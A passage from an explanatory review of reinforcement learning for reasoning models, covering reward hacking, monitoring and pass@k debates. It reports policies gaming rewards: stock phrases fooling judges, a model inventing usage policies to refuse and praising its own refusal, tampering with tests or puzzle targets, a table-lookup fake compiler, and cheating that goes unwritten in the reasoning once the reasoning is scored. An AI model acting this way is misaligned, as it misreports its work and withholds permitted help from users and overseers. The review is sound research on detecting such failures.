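| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt did. To train a better judge, Master-RM, the researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Master-RM rejected nearly all the empty responses, including phrases absent from its training data, and still agreed closely with people on real answers.

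OpenAI o1 and Claude 4 mostly resisted these phrases, but a policy can search for more effective ones during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Policies trained by judges that scored without reasoning first showed the familiar pattern of rising reward and falling gold score. Policies trained by judges that reasoned first got both high rewards and very high gold scores, which looked like a success.

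But the answers showed that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising the refusal. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b and on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The gold judge's prompt already contained a rule against such tricks. A second model judge had therefore failed as a safeguard, but anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the trick.

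### Better preference scores, worse reasoning

Training on a helpfulness reward can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a training run in which the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The developers blame biases in the reward model. The problem showed up in the Codeforces results, which weren't part of the helpfulness score.

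This is why DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in that round, so the limited exposure did no visible harm there. DeepSeek doesn't report results for any other number of preference-reward steps, so 400 is a practical choice that may not be optimal. Guo and colleagues list reward hacking as an unsolved problem of the method. For tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable reward, they also relied on human-annotated examples.

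### Cheating an answer check

Answer checks are harder to fool than learned models, but a policy can exploit them if it can edit the check or the data the check uses. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number puzzle into a programming task with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a space for the solution, and the other contains the test. The reward is 1 if the test passes. Given 2, 5, 6 and 7 and a target of 24, an honest policy fills in 6×(2+7−5). A cheating policy can write 2+5+6+7 and change the target to 20, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers checked every answer against the original puzzle, but never used this score in training.

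Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The next experiment followed the usual recipe of imitation before reinforcement learning. Models first imitated 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After this imitation, the models almost never cheated, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, hardly cheated at all.

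This matters for distillation because developers routinely keep every solution that passes the check, including successful cheats. The examples also seem to have taught a particular method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming benchmarks.

Tests can also be too narrow without anyone tampering with them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, but the researchers withheld tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the task, and at the 90th percentile it rose by about 27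 points for every tenfold increase in code. Longer searches did not eliminate the gap. The paper calls the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, since a program written in good faith can also fail when its features interact. But some cases were cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

### Should the reward read the reasoning?

DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while its safety model also scored the reasoning, because harmful material can appear anywhere in the response.

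People use a model's reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer, and scoring the reasoning may make that record less reliable. Suppose a policy writes that it will change the puzzle's target, and then does so. If a reward model penalises that sentence, the policy can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence, and the reward is the same in both cases. Search traces have a milder version of this problem, because a reward for tidy reasoning discourages the dead ends and corrections that make a trace informative. It may also teach the model to present a guess as if it had been planned from the start.

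Scoring the reasoning is still useful because checking only the answer gives full marks to lucky guesses, and in a proof the reasoning is the answer. *ScalePRM* also reports a gain in accuracy. A policy trained on the verdicts of a PRM that wrote out its checks averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with known answers. It scored higher on all six, but by only one problem on each of the two AIME tests. With a PRM that judged steps without writing anything, the average was 44.1%, so most of the gain depended on the quality of the judge.

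These results measure only accuracy, so they don't settle the worry that the reasoning may no longer be an honest record. A cautious developer would score the steps on validity, not tone, and would keep any monitor that checks the reasoning for cheating out of the reward.

### How well the remedies work

The KL penalty is the standard protection in RLHF, but it does poorly in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would, though they caution that other settings might give a different result. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from it either. The penalty is still useful for slowing a run down, but it restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones.

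Early stopping requires some measure of true quality, so that the developer knows when to stop, and frequent checkpoints. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, but their policy went from normal to ruined in five steps. Yu and colleagues saved one every 100 steps and kept the one with the best benchmark average. This protects the model but inflates the reported score, because they used the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoint.

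Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers addresses the cause, since the reward model then learns from the text it has to score. *rePIRL* (2026) does this in every round, training its PRM to score expert solutions above the policy's latest attempts. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. DeepSeek rejected retraining for R1 because of the resources it required. Adding examples of a known exploit, as Master-RM did, takes far fewer resources and worked very well for that exploit.

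An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, and a high score counts only where the models agree. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-optimisation. It helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when they share one, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did with the invented usage policies.

Combining the learned reward with answer checks has the best evidence of any remedy used during training. Cheng and colleagues' runs with the PRM alone all eventually failed, but adding a small share of known answers kept training stable as long as the PRM's weight was not too high. Having a program check definite facts also made Yu and colleagues' judge harder to exploit.

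Of these methods, only held-out grading reliably reveals exploitation, though it doesn't prevent it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends programs that test answers, fixed judges from another model family and occasional expert audits, all kept outside the training loop. Given the results of Liu and colleagues, a judge from another family should not be used alone.

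### A checklist for monitoring a run

The most important measure is accuracy on held-out problems that a person or an exact program grades. The other measures take less effort to collect, so a developer can record them at every step and use them to decide when to look more closely.

| What to record | Warning sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, graded exactly or by people | It falls or stalls while the reward rises | Tiwari and colleagues |
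| Abilities that the reward does not measure | A steady decline | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Response length and share cut off at the limit | A sudden jump, or a drop to a few words | Cheng and colleagues; Zhao, Liu and colleagues |
| Repetition, counted separately for answers marked correct | Any rise from zero | Cheng and colleagues |
| Steps per solution | Steady growth, or a drop to one | *ScalePRM* |
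| Final answers per response | None, or more than one | *Better Call Reward*; *ScalePRM* |
| KL divergence | A sudden surge | Zhao, Liu and colleagues |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | Most groups, so that the policy learns almost nothing | *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* |
| The judge's score for blank and stock responses | Anything above zero | Zhao, Liu and colleagues |
| Changes to test files or to the problem itself | Any change, including in the imitation data | Khalifa and colleagues |
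| A sample of the highest-scoring answers, read by a person | Refusals, self-praise or text unrelated to the question | Liu and colleagues |

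## Testing whether the model has learned to search

A model can score higher after training without having learned to search. In the Game of 24, a model may make 24 from 2, 5, 6 and 7 more often because it tries a step, recognises a dead end and goes back. It may also have learned to start with 7−5=2, which is useful but involves no search. Or it may write "wait, let me check" without the check improving its answer. For example, after imitation alone, most of *Satori*'s revisions turned right answers into wrong ones.

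### Four tests

The easiest test is to change how many tokens the model may write. With a higher limit, a model that searches can explore more branches, so it should keep solving more puzzles as the limit rises, while a model that relies on a good first guess gains little once it has room to finish that guess. Accuracy can also rise just because the limit cuts off fewer answers, so the tester should look especially at puzzles where the model's first attempt failed.

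Starting the model's answer with a wrong step takes away the benefit of a good first guess. For example, the tester writes 6×7=42 and lets the model continue. The model has to abandon that step to solve the puzzle. The planted errors should include ones the model itself makes. Xiang and colleagues reproduce a result by Kumar and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to correct a first attempt. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's attempts but worse at correcting its own.

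The tester can also use harder puzzles than those in the training data. In Countdown, four numbers allow 1,152 sequences of calculations, and five allow 46,080. Memorised openings should help much less with five numbers, while a search procedure still works but takes longer. Difficulty is harder to control in ordinary mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even in 1,024 attempts. Every tested model failed the same 41 problems, and at least one model failed each problem in a larger set of 181. Solving these would show that training had extended what a model can solve, but not whether it did so through search or new knowledge.

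The most demanding test compares the search with independent attempts that use the same computation. A model that writes one search of 4,000 tokens could instead have written eight independent attempts of 500 tokens each. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of the eight succeeds 83% of the time, so the search has to succeed more than 83% of the time to be worth having.

### When written search loses to independent attempts

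*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* made this comparison with small models trained from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, one model learned from full records of a depth-first search, which follows a line to its end before going back. The other learned only from the correct solutions in those records. When tested, the first model wrote a single search of up to 4,096 tokens, while the second wrote many short answers and got credit if any was correct. The researchers gave both models the same number of arithmetic operations rather than the same number of tokens, because the computation needed to attend to earlier text grows with the square of its length.

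Independent attempts did better than written search on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. The researchers attribute much of this to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown solution with four numbers has three steps, so starting again discards little work. The Sudoku boards had about 60 empty cells. A solver that was right 98% of the time on each cell would fill all 60 correctly in only 30% of attempts, and starting again would discard all the cells it had filled correctly.

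The quality of the training records mattered too. The search program had solved 57% of the Countdown training puzzles and 98% of the Sudoku boards. On Countdown, increasing model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters helped the model that wrote only solutions but not the one that wrote out searches. When the last step of each search was left out of the training records, the two models performed about equally well. The search model could evidently do that step without writing it down, so writing it had wasted computation.

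The researchers then trained both Countdown models with GRPO on puzzles from the earlier training. The model that wrote searches reached nearly 70% at the largest budget, well above the 57% of the program it had learned from. The set of puzzles it solved within a given number of mistakes also became less similar to the program's. Imitation alone can't explain these results, so they are good evidence that the model learned to search. After GRPO, the other model solved just over 40% of the test puzzles on its first attempt, and further attempts added little. But before GRPO it had already solved each of those puzzles at least once in 64 attempts, so the training made it better at guessing solutions it could already reach.

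The independent attempts had an advantage because a program could check their answers perfectly without extra compute. When no program can recognise the right answer, some other method has to choose among the attempts, which makes written search more attractive.

### Four habits of successful models

The starting model also affects how much reinforcement learning helps. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with identical PPO runs of 250 steps. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

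The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking intermediate results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. In a Game of 24 with the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 7, working backward could mean noticing that 24÷6=4 and then looking for a way to make 4 from the other three numbers, such as 2+7−5. Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts.

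To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before starting reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it had not simply learned correct solutions. When the examples contained placeholder tokens of the same length instead of reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, which rules out extra length as the explanation. They also continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for the habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. This version improved about as much as Qwen, while a control version trained on text without the habits did not.

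The researchers changed the models' habits and kept the later training the same, so this is much better evidence than a correlation, though it comes from small models and one kind of puzzle. The experiment also gives a reason not to measure search by counting phrases like "wait". Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. A count of checking phrases would have suggested that it was searching less.

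### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can reveal a loss that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%. After training, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@16 falls to 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above that. The base model has the higher pass@k from seven attempts onward.

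Testers normally draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Pass@k measures variety between separate answers. A model that tries both 6×7 and 7−5 within every answer gains little from repeated sampling, so a flat pass@k curve may mean that the model now searches within each answer. Models compared at the same k may also use different amounts of computation. If training makes answers four times as long, generating 64 of them takes at least as much computation as generating 256 of the old ones.

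### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can reach?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training with answer checks makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but teaches it no new ways of reasoning. They compared base and trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

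A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one chain of thought was sound.

They also measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y_<t))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and P is the base model's probability for each one. A low value means that the base model finds the text predictable. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, and Yue and colleagues conclude that its lines of reasoning were already in the base model. This is weaker than it sounds. They used two problems, and perplexity averages over every token. If training replaces one token of probability 0.5 with one of probability 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, the perplexity rises by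 only 0.6%, although that token may be the idea that solves the problem.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern on easier problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all of them within 64 samples.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well above its base model at every k they tested, probably because imitation can introduce new steps.

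The main opposing work is ProRL (2025). According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. The 2026 paper tries to reconcile the two positions with a theorem. As k grows, pass@k depends increasingly on the hardest problems, because both models solve the rest almost every time. If training lowers success on those problems, and the test contains enough of them, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one. The base model need not overtake if training doesn't lower success on them. Pan and colleagues report a similar view, that training sharpens choices on problems the base model already solves and may teach new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

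### Many published crossings are uncertain

Both sides of the dispute had assumed that the pass@k curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether they do. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang's test requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one, on the same problems. Using limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models.

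Changing the token limit alone could change whether the curves crossed. For the model DeepScaleR-1.5B, they didn't cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed unreliably at 16,000, and crossed reliably at 32,000. The base model wrote longer answers, and the 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of them, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's.

Yang then tested four models with a limit of 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data.

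| Trained model | Difference from base, 1 attempt (points) | Difference from base, 128 attempts (points) | Reliable crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL's model therefore falls behind its base model by about 22 problems in 1,060. This is evidence against the claim that long training keeps a model ahead in general, though the model may still have gained on other kinds of task. The two 7-billion-parameter models show no sign of a meaningful loss up to 128 attempts. However, failing to detect a loss is sometimes only weak evidence that there is none. With 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, Yang's test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss as small as the one estimated for ProRL at 16,000 tokens. Adding problems raises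 that chance much more than adding answers per problem.

By this test, some confident conclusions drawn from single results look premature. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that such training "does not expand" what a model can do. On a benchmark of 30 problems, a drop of that size would amount to one problem.

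Where the crossing is real, a small group of problems causes it. The base model behind ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang found that training raised the success rate on most problems the base model had solved only once, but the trained model never solved between 2% and 3% of the problems the base model could solve. On these, it kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of them when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

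Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and sampled 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind. A version trained by imitation stayed ahead of the base model throughout, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding for distillation.

### Gains hidden by losses

A falling average can also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. The gains came early, while the losses accumulated as training continued. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1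 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the opposite order, in which the range of problems a model can solve narrows first and expands after prolonged training. The effect of training longer therefore probably depends on the training recipe.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its true success rate is probably around 1/8, and it will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model produces. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, their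 method can learn when all eight answers are wrong, because it gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the others. This shifts probability from those answers to all the others.

They then built a version that gives the most weight to problems with few successes. It matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it reached 63.3% against the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. But it was somewhat less reliable than GRPO, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on OlympiadBench against GRPO's 39.6%. These results come from 7-billion-parameter models and one training set.

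Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as expanding a model's capability if the model can now solve a problem that the base model would never solve, however many attempts it had. No experiment can show this, and Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so for some problems that look newly solvable, training may only have made very rare successes less rare. For a developer, that improvement can still determine whether the model solves a problem in practice.

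### Where the alternatives disappear

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for where in an answer variety disappears. They used Countdown because a program can list every solution to a puzzle, and they grouped the solutions by their first number and operator. During PPO training of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275. Over 320 attempts per puzzle, the share of all solutions the model found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

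After training, the model rarely started the other solutions anymore. It produced a valid solution from a given rarely used group 1.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% when the researchers supplied only the opening, such as "Let me try: 4 ×". Training had even made the model better at finishing from a given opening. Mixing the weights of its later layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by 37%, without reducing its accuracy on a single attempt.

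This is roughly what we would expect from a model that has learned better first guesses. But the loss is relative to an early checkpoint. The untrained model found only 9.7% of solutions, partly because fewer than 3% of its answers had a valid format. The PPO run also limited each answer to 256 tokens, which left the model little room to write a search. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to alternatives within a long search.

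### What o1's transcripts can establish

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024 without fully explaining how it was trained. Xiang and colleagues looked for signs of search by reading transcripts from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Mode on one mathematics problem. The o1 transcript jumped between lines of thought, returned to the same points and repeated itself, much like text they had produced from a Monte Carlo tree search. R1 checked its work more and moved more smoothly. Gemini tended to finish an attempt and start over. Xiang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI included examples of search in o1's training data, probably in the stage before reinforcement learning. They don't claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers.

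Nathan Lambert argued for a simpler explanation in the Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), written partly to argue against Lambert's own earlier view. Lambert claimed that o1 needed only very large-scale reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable results, without tree search or a reward for each step. Lambert's team had seen "wait, let me check that" appear repeatedly when they trained a model called Tulu 3 on outcome rewards for longer than was useful.

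OpenAI published a graph in which o1's accuracy rose with the computation it used per answer, and many people took this as a sign of search. Lambert points out that the same kind of graph could come from sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. A graph made that way wouldn't be the token-budget test, because nobody would have controlled how long the model thought.

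The two accounts are more similar than they seem. Lambert also suspects that OpenAI used language models to find where a failed chain of thought went wrong and to write a better next step. Lambert calls this method very close in spirit to process rewards. Text made this way would contain mistakes followed by corrections, as a written-out search does.

We can't tell from a transcript which route OpenAI took, because *ASTRO*'s rewritten tree searches and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer checks both led models to check their work and try alternatives. R1-Zero shows that Lambert's route can work, so there is less need to assume that OpenAI used search examples, though it may still have done so.

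Outsiders can learn more about what a closed model does than about how it came to do it. If the service lets them adjust the amount of reasoning, they can measure accuracy at each setting and compare it with the accuracy another model reaches through repeated answers. But price is only a rough guide to computation, and the service could be running several attempts to produce a single reply. Outsiders usually can't insert a wrong step into hidden reasoning. They can put a faulty partial solution in the question, but Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that a model may correct other people's mistakes more readily than its own.

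Anyone can run all four tests on a model with open weights. To find out what reinforcement learning added, they also need the model from before that training, which Yang had for every comparison. Only the developer's records can show whether the training data included written searches.
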